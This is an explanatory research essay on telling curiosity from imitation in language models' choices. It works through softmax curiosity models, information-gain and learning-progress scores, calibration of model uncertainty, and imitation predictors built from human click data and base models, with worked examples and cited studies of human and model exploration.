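# Telling curiosity from imitation in language models trained on the text of curious people

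## The problem: the training text already records human curiosity

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of writing to predict how a text continues. Developers now let these models run for long stretches without telling them what to do next. A model may choose which encyclopedia page to read, which question to put to a user or which small experiment to run. Some of this behavior can look inquisitive, such as leaving a subject the model handles well for one it handles badly, or replying with a question when a plain answer would have been enough.

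Such behaviour has two plausible sources. The model may favour options it could learn something from, or it may continue text as people would, and the people who wrote its training text were very often trying to find something out. To tell these apart, a researcher expresses each explanation as a statistical model of the choices and checks which forecasts them better. The *subject model* is the language model whose choices the researcher wants to explain. In a *curiosity model*, the chance of a choice rises with how much the subject model could learn from it. An *imitation predictor* forecasts a choice from what human writers do in the same context, with no term for what the subject model would learn. But the two can make almost the same forecasts, so comparing them may not show which explanation is right.

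Here, "curiosity" means a pattern of choice, not a feeling. The usual definition also includes a motive. *Curiosity as filling, compressing, and reconfiguring knowledge networks* (2022) defines curiosity as an "internally motivated search for information". Even in people, motives are hard to infer from choices. In one laboratory experiment, 149 participants browsed Wikipedia for 15 minutes a day over three weeks. Some jumped between distant subjects, and others stayed among closely linked articles. In *Architectural styles of curiosity in global Wikipedia mobile app readership*, Zhou, Patankar and colleagues (2024) call the jumpers "busybodies" and treat jumping as one style of curiosity. *Boredom and curiosity* treats the same jumping as a sign of boredom, so the clicks alone can't settle which reading is right. For a language model, the claim worth testing is therefore narrower: that it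 chooses an option more often when it could learn more from it.

### How a language model learns, and what it chooses

A language model is first trained to predict text. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token the author wrote a little more probable. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a family of models built this way, and the release includes the data and intermediate versions for every stage. The first stage used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, much of it text crawled from the web, along with academic papers. The second used another 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen code, mathematics and question answering, and the third used long documents. A model that has learned only to predict text, before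 any later training as an assistant, is called a *base model*.

Prediction on this scale takes more than memory. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give the example that a model needs to know how to multiply to correctly continue a worked solution to 347 × 28. They argue that, similarly, a model has to simulate the people in a web forum thread, including their goals, to predict the next post. If someone in the thread wants to know why a pump keeps failing, the most likely next post may well be a question about the pump.

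Developers then turn the base model into an assistant by training it on example dialogues (supervised tuning), on pairs of better and worse answers (preference tuning), and often on tasks with checkable results, where training reinforces successful attempts (reinforcement learning). Marks and colleagues describe this training as refining one character, the Assistant, from the many the model learned to simulate. They are unsure how complete that description is.

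A language model makes a choice by producing text. Suppose a program offers it two articles, A and B. The model computes a probability for each answer, and the program uses those probabilities to draw one answer and opens that article. The problem arises because the same computation that predicts human writing also makes the choice.

*Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments of roughly this form on five models that are now old, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each model was offered two tasks and had to choose one and carry it out. In separate sessions, it rated its motivation for each task from 0 to 100. When a model chose the same task in both of two repetitions, it had rated that task about 12 points higher on average than the rejected one. When its choice changed between repetitions, the ratings did not differ significantly. The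 paper relies on behaviour alone and makes no claim about inner experience. The result establishes that the models' choices have a stable order. It does not settle why, because the ratings followed the preferences of most human writers, who would also rather explain a piece of code than count to a billion.

Conversations can also involve choices. In a survey for *What Makes a Question Curious?* (2026), participants compared three possible replies to the same user message: a direct answer, a routine follow-up question and a follow-up question that expressed curiosity. A model that gives one of these replies has in effect chosen it over the others, though nobody listed the options for it.

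A simpler case will serve as the running example. At each turn, the subject model opens either article A, on a familiar subject, or article B, on an unfamiliar one. "Familiar" means the subject model could already predict most of the article. Over many turns, it opens B more often than A. A curiosity model easily explains this, since the subject model can learn more from B. But people also tend to move on eventually after reading several articles on one subject, and they write about doing so.

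### From human searching to model choices

People wanted to know things, and their searching shaped what they wrote. The model learned to continue such writing, and its choices resemble a search. This resemblance could arise even if nothing inside the model tracks what it has yet to learn.

Charles Darwin's reading is the best-measured case of the start of this chain. Murdock, Allen and DeDeo (2015), in *Exploration and Exploitation of Victorian Science in Darwin's Reading Notebooks*, found the full text of 665 of the 687 English non-fiction books that Darwin listed between 1837 and 1860. They described each book as a mixture of 80 topics, which software had inferred from the words. The surprise of the next book Darwin read, in bits, is the sum over all topics of qᵢ log₂(qᵢ/pᵢ), where pᵢ is the share of topic i in what he had read before and qᵢ is its share in the next book. This sum is called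 the KL divergence.

Darwin's surprise from one book to the next averaged 10.78 bits. When the researchers shuffled his reading list, without placing any book before its publication date, the average was 11.41, so he kept closer to his subject than someone reading the same books in random order. But he was far from avoiding surprise, since always choosing the nearest unread book would have averaged only 2.11 bits. Up to 1854 his jumps were smaller than in the shuffled lists, and from September of that year, when he began sorting his notes on species, they were larger. The list therefore records a search with a direction and phases. The surprise scores measure the distance between books, not what Darwin learned from them, and Murdock and colleagues do not claim that he was typical.

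In *The Development of Darwin's Origin of Species*, Murdock, Allen and DeDeo (2018) compared drafts of the theory with everything Darwin had read by the time he wrote each one. The private essays of 1842 and 1844 differed more from his reading up to then than the *Origin* did in 1859. They conclude that what he read in the intervening fifteen years mattered to what he eventually published. Some of the convergence may arise simply because a longer reading list covers more topics and so tends to be closer to any text.

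Wikipedia shows a link between what many people look up and what gets written. In *The production of information in the attention economy*, Ciampaglia, Flammini and Menczer (2014) studied 93,491 articles created in 2012, counting visits to the pages linked with each one in the week before its creation and the week after. Sometimes those linked pages drew three times as many visits before as after. This pattern was more than a hundred times more likely around a new article than around an old one at a random date. For example, an article on Rhoda Abbott, who survived the *Titanic*, appeared soon after the centenary of the sinking. For most new articles, though, traffic barely changed, and the overall difference between new and old pages was small. Some of the early visits must have come from people preparing to write the articles. Ciampaglia and colleagues leave open whether demand for information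 leads people to write about it.

When demand prompts people to write, what they write may be false. *The role of online attention in the supply of disinformation in Wikipedia* (Elebiary and Ciampaglia, 2023) found that hoax articles tended to follow traffic spikes more than legitimate articles created on the same day did. A model that learned what people pay attention to would therefore not necessarily know where to find accurate information.

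Books and encyclopedia articles mostly preserve what a search turned up. Forums, search logs and chat logs preserve the questions themselves, which are much closer to the choices at issue here. *Quriosity* (Ceraolo, Kharlapenko and colleagues, 2024) compares 13,500 questions that people asked for their own purposes with questions from six standard test sets for language models. A third of the natural questions came from search engines, a third from the question site Quora and a third from conversations with chatbots. Of the natural questions, 68% allowed more than one substantively different answer, compared with 30% of the test questions. Causal questions, about why something happens or how to bring it about, made up 42% of the natural questions and 23% of the test questions. Among the natural questions, the causal share ranged from 22% on search engines to 59% on Quora. Language models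 did most of the labelling, and their agreement with human annotators was reasonable but imperfect. The sources had also filtered their questions before Ceraolo and colleagues collected them, so the percentages describe certain websites better than they describe human curiosity.

A larger collection suggests that human questions are quite predictable from earlier text. In *The Emergence of Causal Curiosity from Prior Causal Belief Networks*, Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected 732,752 Reddit post titles from 2023 that contained the word "why". A language model classified about 669,000 of them as real requests for an explanation. In 15 communities studied closely, an average of 91.7% of the nouns in such titles had already appeared in that community's discussions of causes and effects over the previous three years. Discussions on that scale will contain most of the nouns that any post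 uses, so the overlap alone does not prove that curiosity in particular stays with familiar topics. It should still help an imitation predictor, because what people ask next is closely related to what they were already discussing.

The last step in the chain is the easiest to document, at least for an open model. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces a breakdown of the supervised tuning data for Olmo 3, in which 302,406 examples, about one in seven, come from WildChat. WildChat is a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots, and is also one source of the Quriosity questions. Human questions therefore enter during assistant training as well as through the web text. In assistant training they serve mostly as prompts, because the aim is to improve the assistant's replies.

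### Three explanations for the same choice

Suppose the subject model has opened three articles like A and now opens B. One explanation is *replay*: in human text, something like B tends to follow a run of articles like A, and the model reproduces the typical sequence. Even paths generated from click counts alone can look like learning. In *Search strategies of Wikipedia readers*, Rodi, Loreto and Tria (2017) simulated a walker on English Wikipedia, using click counts from February 2015 for some 14 million pairs of articles. The walker picked each next page in proportion to the counts and had no memory of earlier pages. Its paths still began on broad subjects and narrowed step by step, although it had no knowledge to improve. Most of the walks were very short, so the pattern rests on a minority of longer ones.

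It seems doubtful that language models simply replay the curiosity of the average internet user. In *How Do LLMs Ask Questions?*, Jung, Mun and colleagues compared questions from six families of language models with human questions on Reddit and found that the models asked a narrower range of question types. The models could still be replaying human curiosity if they copy some writers more than others, and the comparison doesn't rule that out.

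The *learned procedure* explanation gives imitation a larger role. People tend to search by noticing where their knowledge is thin and looking there. A model that has to predict millions of such searches may learn the method itself, just as predicting worked multiplication problems favours learning to multiply over memorising answers. It could then open B on subjects where human text has no typical sequence. Such a model would be seeking information, and it would have learned to do so by imitation. An important complication for testing is that the procedure might estimate what a human reader in that position would not know, and the subject model's own gaps may be different.

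*Later training* is the remaining candidate. Reinforcement learning on tasks that a model can solve only by gathering the right facts might produce information-seeking that the base model lacked, or strengthen a tendency already there. Jung and colleagues found that the effects of alignment tuning, which fits a model to human preferences, on question-asking differed between models and between kinds of question. One check is to give the same choices to a base model and to its later versions, which the Olmo 3 release makes possible. But the base stage of Olmo 3 already included some instruction data and written-out reasoning, so this comparison would not fully isolate the effects of later training.

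These explanations do not correspond one-to-one with the two statistical models. If a curiosity model forecasts the choices better than a well-built imitation predictor, that is evidence against replay, but it does little to distinguish a learned procedure from later training. The choices could depend on what the subject model stands to learn in either case. To distinguish these two explanations, researchers have to compare stages of training or change the training itself.

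### Likelihood and identifiability

Researchers can compare two statistical models by their *likelihood*, the probability each model gave to the choices that actually occurred. Suppose the subject model opens B, B, A and B. A curiosity model that gives B a probability of 0.8 at every turn assigns this sequence 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8, or about 0.102. An imitation predictor that gives B a probability of 0.6 assigns it 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.6, or about 0.086. The curiosity model's likelihood is higher by a factor of about 1.2, which is negligible. If the subject model opened B in three-quarters of a hundred turns, the factor would grow to about 70.

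The Darwin study used the same reasoning to date the change in his reading habits. His reading record was about 14 times as likely under a model in which his book-to-book surprise shifted on 16 September 1854 as under a model with no shift. Darwin recorded in his journal that he began work on his species notes one week before that date. Such a ratio ranks only the models being compared and doesn't give the probability that the top-ranked one is true.

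More turns help only if the two forecasts differ. Suppose that human readers in the same position also open the unfamiliar article 80% of the time. The imitation predictor then also gives B a probability of 0.8, and the two likelihoods stay equal no matter how many turns are collected. Two models are *identifiable* on a task if enough data from that task would show which one produced the choices. These two are not identifiable on this task, so a different task is needed. For example, the forecasts would differ for an article on a topic that baffles most people but whose text the subject model can predict almost word for word.

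Research on human browsing has already encountered a milder form of this problem. Zhou and colleagues took the Wikipedia app histories of 482,760 readers in 14 languages, drew each reader's articles as a network, and tested which simulated walks produced similar networks. They scored the difference from 0 (identical) to 1. A walk that favoured popular pages, and arrived from outside Wikipedia about as often as real readers do, scored about 0.3. A foraging walk, with many short steps and an occasional long leap, scored about 0.4. Real people browsing in the laboratory were no closer to the app readers than the popularity walk was. Zhou and colleagues keep both walks as possible mechanisms. The comparison was uneven because they had fitted the foraging walk to the laboratory participants and applied it to the app readers unchanged. The measure is also coarse, since two walks can produce networks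 of much the same shape and still differ from click to click. A likelihood computed over single clicks could detect that difference.

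## Writing curiosity as equations that predict choices

A curiosity model needs a score and a choice rule. The score measures how much the subject model stands to learn from each option, and the rule turns these scores into probabilities of choosing each one. Researchers largely agree on the rule, but psychology and machine learning offer at least five candidates for the score. These usually rank an ordinary pair of articles the same way, but they give noise very different scores.

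To compute scores for the running example, suppose each article reports the answer to one yes/no question, and that such articles are right nine times in ten. The subject model already gives one answer to the question in A a probability of 0.98, and gives each answer to the question in B a probability of 0.5. A third article, C, prints the result of a fair coin toss, with a new toss for every visit, and the description the model sees includes this information. So far the model has opened articles like A eleven times, articles like B twice and C never.

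### Five scores for three articles

*Novelty* depends only on how often the subject model has chosen an option before. One common form is −log₂((n + 1)/(N + K)), where n counts visits to that option, N counts all visits and K is the number of options. A scores −log₂(12/16), or 0.42 bits, B scores 2.42 and C scores 4. (One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.) An option's novelty falls with each visit, whether or not the model learned anything from it. *Novelty is not surprise* points out that novelty-seeking in people favours actions that lead to rarely visited places, even when the person is sure where those actions lead.

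An *uncertainty bonus* rewards options about which the subject model's beliefs are spread out. For a yes/no question, the spread (standard deviation) is √(p(1 − p)), which gives 0.14 for A and 0.50 for B. C scores 0 because the only lasting fact about it is that the coin is fair, and the subject model knows that. Choosing an option because it is uncertain, rather than at random, is *directed exploration*. Some studies use the time since an option was last chosen as a stand-in for uncertainty. *Perceptual Novelty Drives Early Exploration in a Bottom‐Up Manner* fitted such a term to the choices of children and adults, but did not interpret it as uncertainty because a habit of switching would look the same.

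*Surprisal* is −log₂ p(y), where p(y) is the probability the subject model gave to report y before reading it. Before the choice, only the expected surprisal, the average over possible reports, is available. For A, the likelier report has probability 0.98 × 0.9 + 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.884, so the expected surprisal is 0.52 bits. For B and C, it is 1 bit.

*Information gain* is the expected reduction in uncertainty from one observation. *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026) traces it to Lindley in 1956 and writes it as H[p(θ)] − H[p(θ | y)], averaged over the possible observations y. θ is the unknown fact, and H is entropy, the uncertainty of a distribution in bits. For B, the subject model starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about the answer. Either report would move its belief to 0.9, leaving 0.47 bits, so the gain is 0.53 bits. The same calculation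 gives 0.05 for A and 0 for C.

*Learning progress* is the rate at which predictions or performance improve with practice. One version compares the probability of an observation before and after learning from it: log₂ p_after(y) − log₂ p_before(y). Suppose a second, independent article addresses the question in B. Before reading either article, the subject model would assign a probability of 0.5 to the second one reporting "yes". After reading "yes" in the first, it would assign 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The progress is log₂(0.82/0.5), or 0.71 bits. The average is 0.13 bits for A and 0 for C.

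| Score | A (familiar) | B (unfamiliar) | C (coin toss) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty (bits) | 0.42 | 2.42 | 4.00 |
| Uncertainty bonus | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Expected surprisal (bits) | 0.52 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Information gain (bits) | 0.05 | 0.53 | 0 |
| Learning progress (bits) | 0.13 | 0.71 | 0 |

All five scores put B above A. They differ on C, which is the most novel article, as surprising as B, and useless. If the subject model did not know that the coin was fair, the first few tosses would teach it something. If it started out believing that every degree of bias was equally likely, it would gain 0.28 bits from the first toss. After nine heads and nine tails, it would gain only 0.04 bits from the next toss, although the expected surprisal would still be a full bit. An agent that seeks surprise will therefore watch a screen of static forever, which machine learning researchers call the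 "noisy TV" problem.

Learning progress is the least settled of the five. In *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024) ask what an agent should do when its predictions get worse. If progress means a fall in errors, a sudden rise in errors makes it negative, and the agent should leave. If it means the absolute size of the change, the agent should stay and investigate. Chartouny and colleagues favour the absolute version, citing an experiment in which people's exploratory responses rose from 5% to 40% within a few trials of an unannounced change of task. They also say that there is no standard formula. A researcher who reports that "learning progress" fitted a language model's choices therefore has to specify which version they used.

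### Turning scores into probabilities

The standard choice rule is the *softmax*. The probability of choosing option i is exp(βUᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(βUₖ) over all options k, where U is the score. The sensitivity parameter β sets how strongly the scores affect the choice. If the score is information gain and the subject model chooses between A and B, then at β = 0 the scores have no effect and it opens B half the time. At β = 1 it opens B 62% of the time, at β = 2.9 about 80%, and at β = 10 more than 99%. A negative β would describe a subject model that avoids information. Researchers estimate β by finding the value that makes the observed choices most likely. Some papers use a "temperature" instead, which usually means 1/β.

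The softmax depends only on differences between scores. Articles A and B have the same error rate, which adds 0.47 bits to the surprisal of each, so surprisal and information gain predict the same probabilities for this pair at any given β. Novelty can also give B an 80% probability, with a β of 0.69. Choices between A and B therefore cannot show which of the three scores produced them.

The predictions diverge when C is added as an option and the values of β stay the same. Information gain predicts that the subject model will open C 15% of the time, surprisal predicts 44% and novelty predicts 71%. Noise can therefore help distinguish these versions of curiosity from one another, but here it does not distinguish curiosity from imitation.

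A model can combine several scores in a weighted sum, U = w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + …, where each fitted weight measures how much its score affects choices. Studies of language models in bandit tasks (repeated choices among options with unknown payoffs) fit such terms. The softmax multiplies every weight by β, so the data determine only the products βw₁, βw₂ and so on. A paper that reports both β and all the weights therefore has to fix the scale of one or the other by convention.

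### What prediction errors can reveal about information gain

Surprisal is easy to obtain from a language model's token probabilities, but information gain is much harder to obtain. In *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) worked out how far surprisal can substitute for information gain. They consider a frozen model, whose internal numbers no longer change. It can still learn *in context*, meaning its predictions improve as more observations are added to its input text.

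Expected surprisal equals information gain plus irreducible noise. For B, this gives 1.00 = 0.53 + 0.47, and for C, 1.00 = 0 + 1.00. The noise is the uncertainty that would remain even for someone who knew every fixed fact about the environment, so it doesn't shrink as the agent learns. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) stresses that what counts as irreducible depends on what the learner can observe. For example, if one author wrote all the unreliable articles, a model that could see the byline could predict some of the errors.

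The second result is negative. Elmoznino and colleagues prove that for any score combining finitely many of the frozen model's predicted probabilities, there is an environment where the score's average differs from the true information gain. They do this by constructing two environments in which the score has the same average but the information gain is different. The problem arises when actions change the state of the environment and the outcomes are partly random. For example, if a room in a text game floods at random, seeing the flood improves the forecast of the next moment even for a player who knows all the rules, so better prediction doesn't reliably show that the player has learned something.

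The obstacle disappears when the result of an action depends on the action and the unknown facts, but not on the current state. Choosing from a fixed menu of articles meets this condition, because opening one article does not change what the others contain. For such cases, Elmoznino and colleagues derive lower and upper bounds on information gain. The upper bound is the version of learning progress in the table. The lower bound is how much the observation improves the prediction of all later observations, compared with masking it from the history. With only one later article on the question in B, the lower bound is 0.32 bits, the true gain is 0.53 and the upper bound is 0.71. More later articles on the same question would raise the lower bound towards 0.53.

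They then trained agents to collect data by maximising each score. The three tasks were estimating an unknown function from measurements that were noisy in known places, playing the code-breaking game Mastermind, and playing a game of discovering how potions transform stones. Agents trained on surprisal did well in the noise-free versions of the two games, but in all three tasks with noise they learned less than agents choosing at random. Agents trained on the other two scores still learned well with noise.

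The proofs assume a predictor that updates its beliefs exactly as probability theory requires, and the experiments used small networks trained for each task. General language models don't meet the proofs' assumption. *BED-LLM* (2025), which computes information gain from a language model's own probabilities, describes one inconsistency. A consistent reasoner gets the same joint probability whether it starts from a belief about the answer and predicts the report, or starts from the report and infers the answer. Language models generally don't, so the estimated gain depends on which direction the researcher picks. *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) adds that the gain from a single step can be misleading when a dull choice now leads to informative ones later. For example, an index page would score badly even if it linked to informative pages.

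Learning progress is straightforward to compute for a language model. In *WorldLLM*, Levy, Colas and colleagues (2025) had a small language model predict events in a text game about growing plants and animals. A second model wrote hypotheses about the game's rules, and these went into the first model's prompt. They measured progress as the absolute change in the log-probability that the first model gave an event when new hypotheses replaced the old ones. Tracking single events often gave noisy estimates, so they also averaged over six types of event. For a reading task, averaging over many articles on one subject should reduce the noise in the same way.

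### Evidence that people choose by learning progress

Human experiments are the main reason to take learning progress seriously as an explanation of free choice. In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (2021), Ten, Kaushik and colleagues gave 382 people an online game with four families of monsters. On each of 250 turns, a participant picked a family, saw one of its members, guessed which of two foods it liked and learned whether the guess was right. In the easiest family, one visible feature determined the food. The second family also had an irrelevant feature. In the third, a combination of two features determined the food, and in the fourth, the food was random. The researchers let about half the participants play as they wished and told the rest to learn as much as possible for a test.

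Ten and colleagues fitted a softmax with two terms: the share of correct guesses in the last 15 attempts at a family, and learning progress, which is the absolute difference between accuracy in the first ten and the last nine of those attempts. They compared models by AIC, a measure of misfit that adds a penalty for each fitted parameter. The two-term model had an average AIC of 492, compared with 693 for random choice, and it beat both one-term models for 71% of participants who expected a test and 74% of the others. Among people who mainly followed learning progress, 64% mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of those who mainly sought low accuracy, many of whom got stuck on the random family.

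The fit is stronger evidence that learning progress influences choices than that people generally prefer it. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average weight on learning progress was 0.08 in one group and 0.06 in the other, with a standard deviation above 0.6. The formula also has a flaw that would matter for language models. It takes an absolute value over a few attempts, so someone who only guesses on the random family still shows an average "progress" of about 0.14.

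People can make progress without performing any better. A person trying combinations on a lock fails every time until the last, but each failure rules out a combination. In *Latent Learning Progress Drives Autonomous Goal Selection in Human Reinforcement Learning*, Molinaro, Colas and colleagues tested whether people respond to such hidden progress. Their 175 participants made 144 free choices among six potions, then tried to brew the chosen potion by putting ingredients in the right order. The researchers scored latent progress as 1 minus the share of possible recipes already tried, and the score dropped to 0 once a participant found the recipe.

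A model with performance and this latent score best described an estimated 63% of participants, and the model with performance and ordinary learning progress best described 12%. Most of the rest fitted a model that added the relations between potions to the latent score. The fitted weights on performance and on the latent score were both negative on average, so people favoured potions they had not yet solved but were close to solving. Adding a term for the habit of repeating the last choice, which could produce the same pattern, did not change the ranking of the models. Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) have since given the potion task to language models in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*.

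Other experiments found that both learning progress and novelty guide exploration. *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues) found that people stayed longer in environments where they were learning faster, and chose their next environment by its expected learning progress and its novelty. *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues, 2024) found that both factors also guided 102 four-year-olds playing a hiding game.

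The most direct challenge comes from *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* (Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues, 2025), in which 57 people searched a maze of 61 images for cash prizes. Fifty of the images formed a region where most actions led to a random image. An agent seeking information gain would eventually stop seeking out this region. Participants who had found only the smallest prize kept returning to the region, at a rate that did not fall over four further rounds, and even some who had found the largest prize kept exploring there. Novelty predicted held-out choices better than information gain or surprise did. Because participants were searching for money, the result may not carry over to choices made purely to learn, but it shows that a human-like explorer need not avoid noise.

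### Whose uncertainty the score should measure

Every score except novelty requires a set of beliefs, and a curiosity model must use the subject model's own. Suppose an article D explains the fault codes of an obsolete printer. A typical reader would assign each of the two possible answers a probability of 0.5, but the subject model has seen the manual and assigns the right one 0.98. With the reader's beliefs, D has an information gain of 0.53 bits, and the softmax with β = 2.9 predicts that the subject model will open D over A 80% of the time. With the subject model's beliefs, the information gain is only 0.05 bits, the same as for A, and the prediction is 50%.

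The opposite is true of a local election held after the subject model's training ended. Residents know who won, but the model has no information about the result. Whether it prefers D or the election result shows whether its preference follows gaps in human knowledge (D) or in its own (the election result).

A score computed from a typical reader's uncertainty therefore belongs in an imitation predictor, whatever its formula. It is easy to mistake such a score for a measure of the model's own curiosity, for instance when people rate how unfamiliar the articles are or when the score uses another language model's uncertainty. Novelty, measured as the count of visits in a session, doesn't separate curiosity from imitation either, because the count is the same whoever made the visits and a human writer would respond to it too.

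### Measuring the subject model's own uncertainty

The textbook definition equates the uncertainty that more knowledge would remove with the information shared between the model's output and its internal parameters. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* notes that this can't be approximated well for language models, because they have too many parameters and these are often inaccessible. Researchers therefore use substitutes. They should take each measurement before the choice and in a separate copy of the conversation, so that the questions don't influence what the subject model opens next.

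The easiest substitute to measure is the probability that the model assigns to each answer of a multiple-choice question. Its weakness is *calibration*, the match between confidence and accuracy. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared base and assistant versions of six older open models. For the smaller Qwen3 model, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 4 percentage points in the base version and 24 in the assistant version. Across the six models, assistant training added about 13 points to the gap, and the chat format added almost 3 more.

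Asking a model to state its confidence did not solve the problem. In a test that included both right and wrong answers, the percentages stated by the assistant versions in chat format were off by 41 to 71 points. The models were also more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's, and presenting it as the user's reduced the error.

Overconfidence lowers the score. If the subject model reports 0.9 confidence on questions it gets right 60% of the time, the information gain for an article like B comes out at 0.21 bits, while the model's real accuracy would imply 0.51. It is debatable which number the curiosity model should use. Accuracy shows how much the subject model could learn, but its choices may depend on the inflated confidence, if they depend on either, so it is safer to fit both versions.

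For open questions, the researcher can sample many answers to the same question, group them by meaning and compute the entropy of the groups, −Σ(nₖ/n) log₂(nₖ/n), where nₖ of the n answers fall in group k. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) describes this as a discrete form of *semantic entropy*. Ten identical answers give 0 bits, and ten answers split into groups of four, three and three give 1.57 bits.

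This measure can be too low or too high. A model that repeats the same wrong answer every time scores 0, as *Semantic Energy* (2025) points out, so its error looks like knowledge. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026) shows that "in the 1920s" and "in the early 20th century" fall into separate groups and inflate the entropy, although the first implies the second. A vague question also produces varied answers, even from a model that has learned the relevant facts. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) gives the example "Who won the championship in 2024?", which does not name the sport.

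Calibration also depends on training. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampled answers from models of many sizes and found that base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, in a word or a sentence. The kind of reinforcement learning used to train assistants broke the calibration, and so did reasoning step by step before answering. The subject models that look most curious are usually assistants that reason at length, so this measure is least trustworthy for them.

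Testing the subject model with probe questions avoids relying on its confidence. The researcher writes questions that each article would answer and marks the model's replies. Giving a copy of the model the article and asking again measures learning progress directly. But that measurement uses information from after the choice, so a score meant to predict the choice has to come from earlier articles on the same subject. Each question should also have a single clear answer because, as *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) explains, ambiguity would otherwise be mistaken for missing knowledge.

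The main difficulty is the number of questions required. With 20 questions on a subject and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about 11 percentage points, and the standard error of the difference between two such sets is about 16. To detect an improvement of 10 points, a researcher needs several hundred questions per subject, or has to pool many subjects and give up tracking each one.

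## Building an imitation predictor that is a fair rival

A curiosity model's win means little unless we know which predictor it beat. Suppose the subject model opens article B on 80 of 100 turns. A curiosity model that gives B a probability of 0.8 on each turn assigns this record a probability more than 200 million times as high as a coin toss would, but it only ties with an imitation predictor that also gives B 0.8.

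Imitation predictors range from models with a couple of fitted habits to neural networks trained on millions of human choices. The more complex ones generally forecast human behaviour better, but they are harder to inspect, and it is less certain that they contain only imitation.

### Habits of position and repetition

The simplest predictor uses only the order of the menu and the list of earlier choices, not what the articles are about. It adds one fixed bonus to the option listed first and another to any option of the same kind as the last article opened. The same bonuses can be added to a curiosity model's softmax. With β = 2.9 and information gain alone, the curiosity model predicts that the subject model opens B 80% of the time. Adding a bonus of 1 for repeating changes this to 60% after an article like A and 92% after an article like B.

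Language models have such habits. In the potion game, Molinaro and colleagues found that most of the models they tested favoured the first potion on the list, while people did not. Most of the models also picked the same potion twice in a row more often than people, who did so 54% of the time.

These habits are probably not always imitation. *Exploration–Exploitation Mechanisms in Recurrent Neural Networks and Human Learners* (Tuzsus, Brands and colleagues, 2024) compared 31 people with neural networks on a game with four options whose payoffs drifted over 300 turns. Both tended to repeat choices, including choices from several turns back, and the networks did so more strongly. The networks had learned from rewards alone, so they can't have copied the habit from people.

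Position and repetition terms therefore belong in both models. Leaving out repetition can also hide curiosity, because a subject model that sticks with familiar articles out of habit seems to be avoiding uncertain ones. Tuzsus and colleagues cite several studies of this problem, which can push estimates of directed exploration down or even below zero. But a predictor built only from habits is very weak. For example, it can't explain why the subject model would open B on the first turn if the menu order is random.

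### Counting what people did next

A transition table records how often people moved from one item to another. Its counts can come from the Wikipedia click data behind Rodi, Loreto and Tria's simulated walker, or from chat logs, which preserve the order of one person's questions. Suppose 10,000 readers left the page the subject model has just read, and 480 of them went to B and 120 to A. With only A and B on the menu, the table gives B a probability of 480/600, or 80%. This assumes that removing the other links wouldn't change the ratio. That assumption would be wrong if most of the other readers had been looking for something close to A.

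Tables capture common sequences, including ones that no researcher would have thought of. Their main weakness is that they keep track of little history. A table of single steps makes the same forecast after one article on a subject as after five, so it can't represent people getting tired of the subject. Tables of longer histories need far more data, because 1,000 subjects make a billion possible runs of three. Many of those runs will have a count of zero, and a single choice with a predicted probability of zero would make the likelihood of the whole record zero. To prevent this, researchers usually add a small number to every count, or merge subjects into broad categories and lose detail.

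A table has one advantage over every predictor further up the ladder. It holds only counts of human moves, so it cannot contain a hidden procedure that responds to the subject model's own gaps in knowledge.

### A base model in place of human writers

A base model can forecast sequences that nobody has counted. The researcher presents the situation as a document written by a person, such as a diary of articles read so far, and computes the probability of each option as the next entry. If B gets 0.012 and A gets 0.003, with the rest going to other continuations, the predictor gives B 80%. Long titles get low probabilities however interesting they are, because the probability of a title is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Short labels avoid this, as long as the researcher also swaps the labels and averages the results.

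*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that base models suit this role. The team assembled Psych-201, a collection of almost 26 million responses by 208,021 people in psychology experiments, and measured how well three families of language models predicted each response. Base models did better than their assistant versions in almost every comparison. The average difference was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for models trained to reason, but in the Qwen family it grew from 0.02 to 0.16 over four generations. The assistant versions were also less accurate, so overconfidence alone doesn't explain the difference. Asking a chatbot what a person would open next is therefore easier than using a base model, but probably works less well.

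Unlike laboratory transcripts, people's own accounts of their free reading cover only some of what they read, and presumably more often what interested them. A base model that continues a reading diary therefore predicts the reading people report, which may look more inquisitive than the reading they actually do.

### Centaur, a network trained on human choices

Networks trained on records of what people chose are at the top of the ladder. The best known is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues introduced in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). They transcribed 160 psychology experiments into plain text to make a dataset called Psych-101, with 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people. Each transcript covers one person's session, with the instructions, what the person saw, each choice and any feedback. They trained Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta,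 to predict the choices. They kept Llama's 70 billion parameters fixed and adjusted only a set of added parameters, 0.15% as many. The training counted only errors in predicting the human responses.

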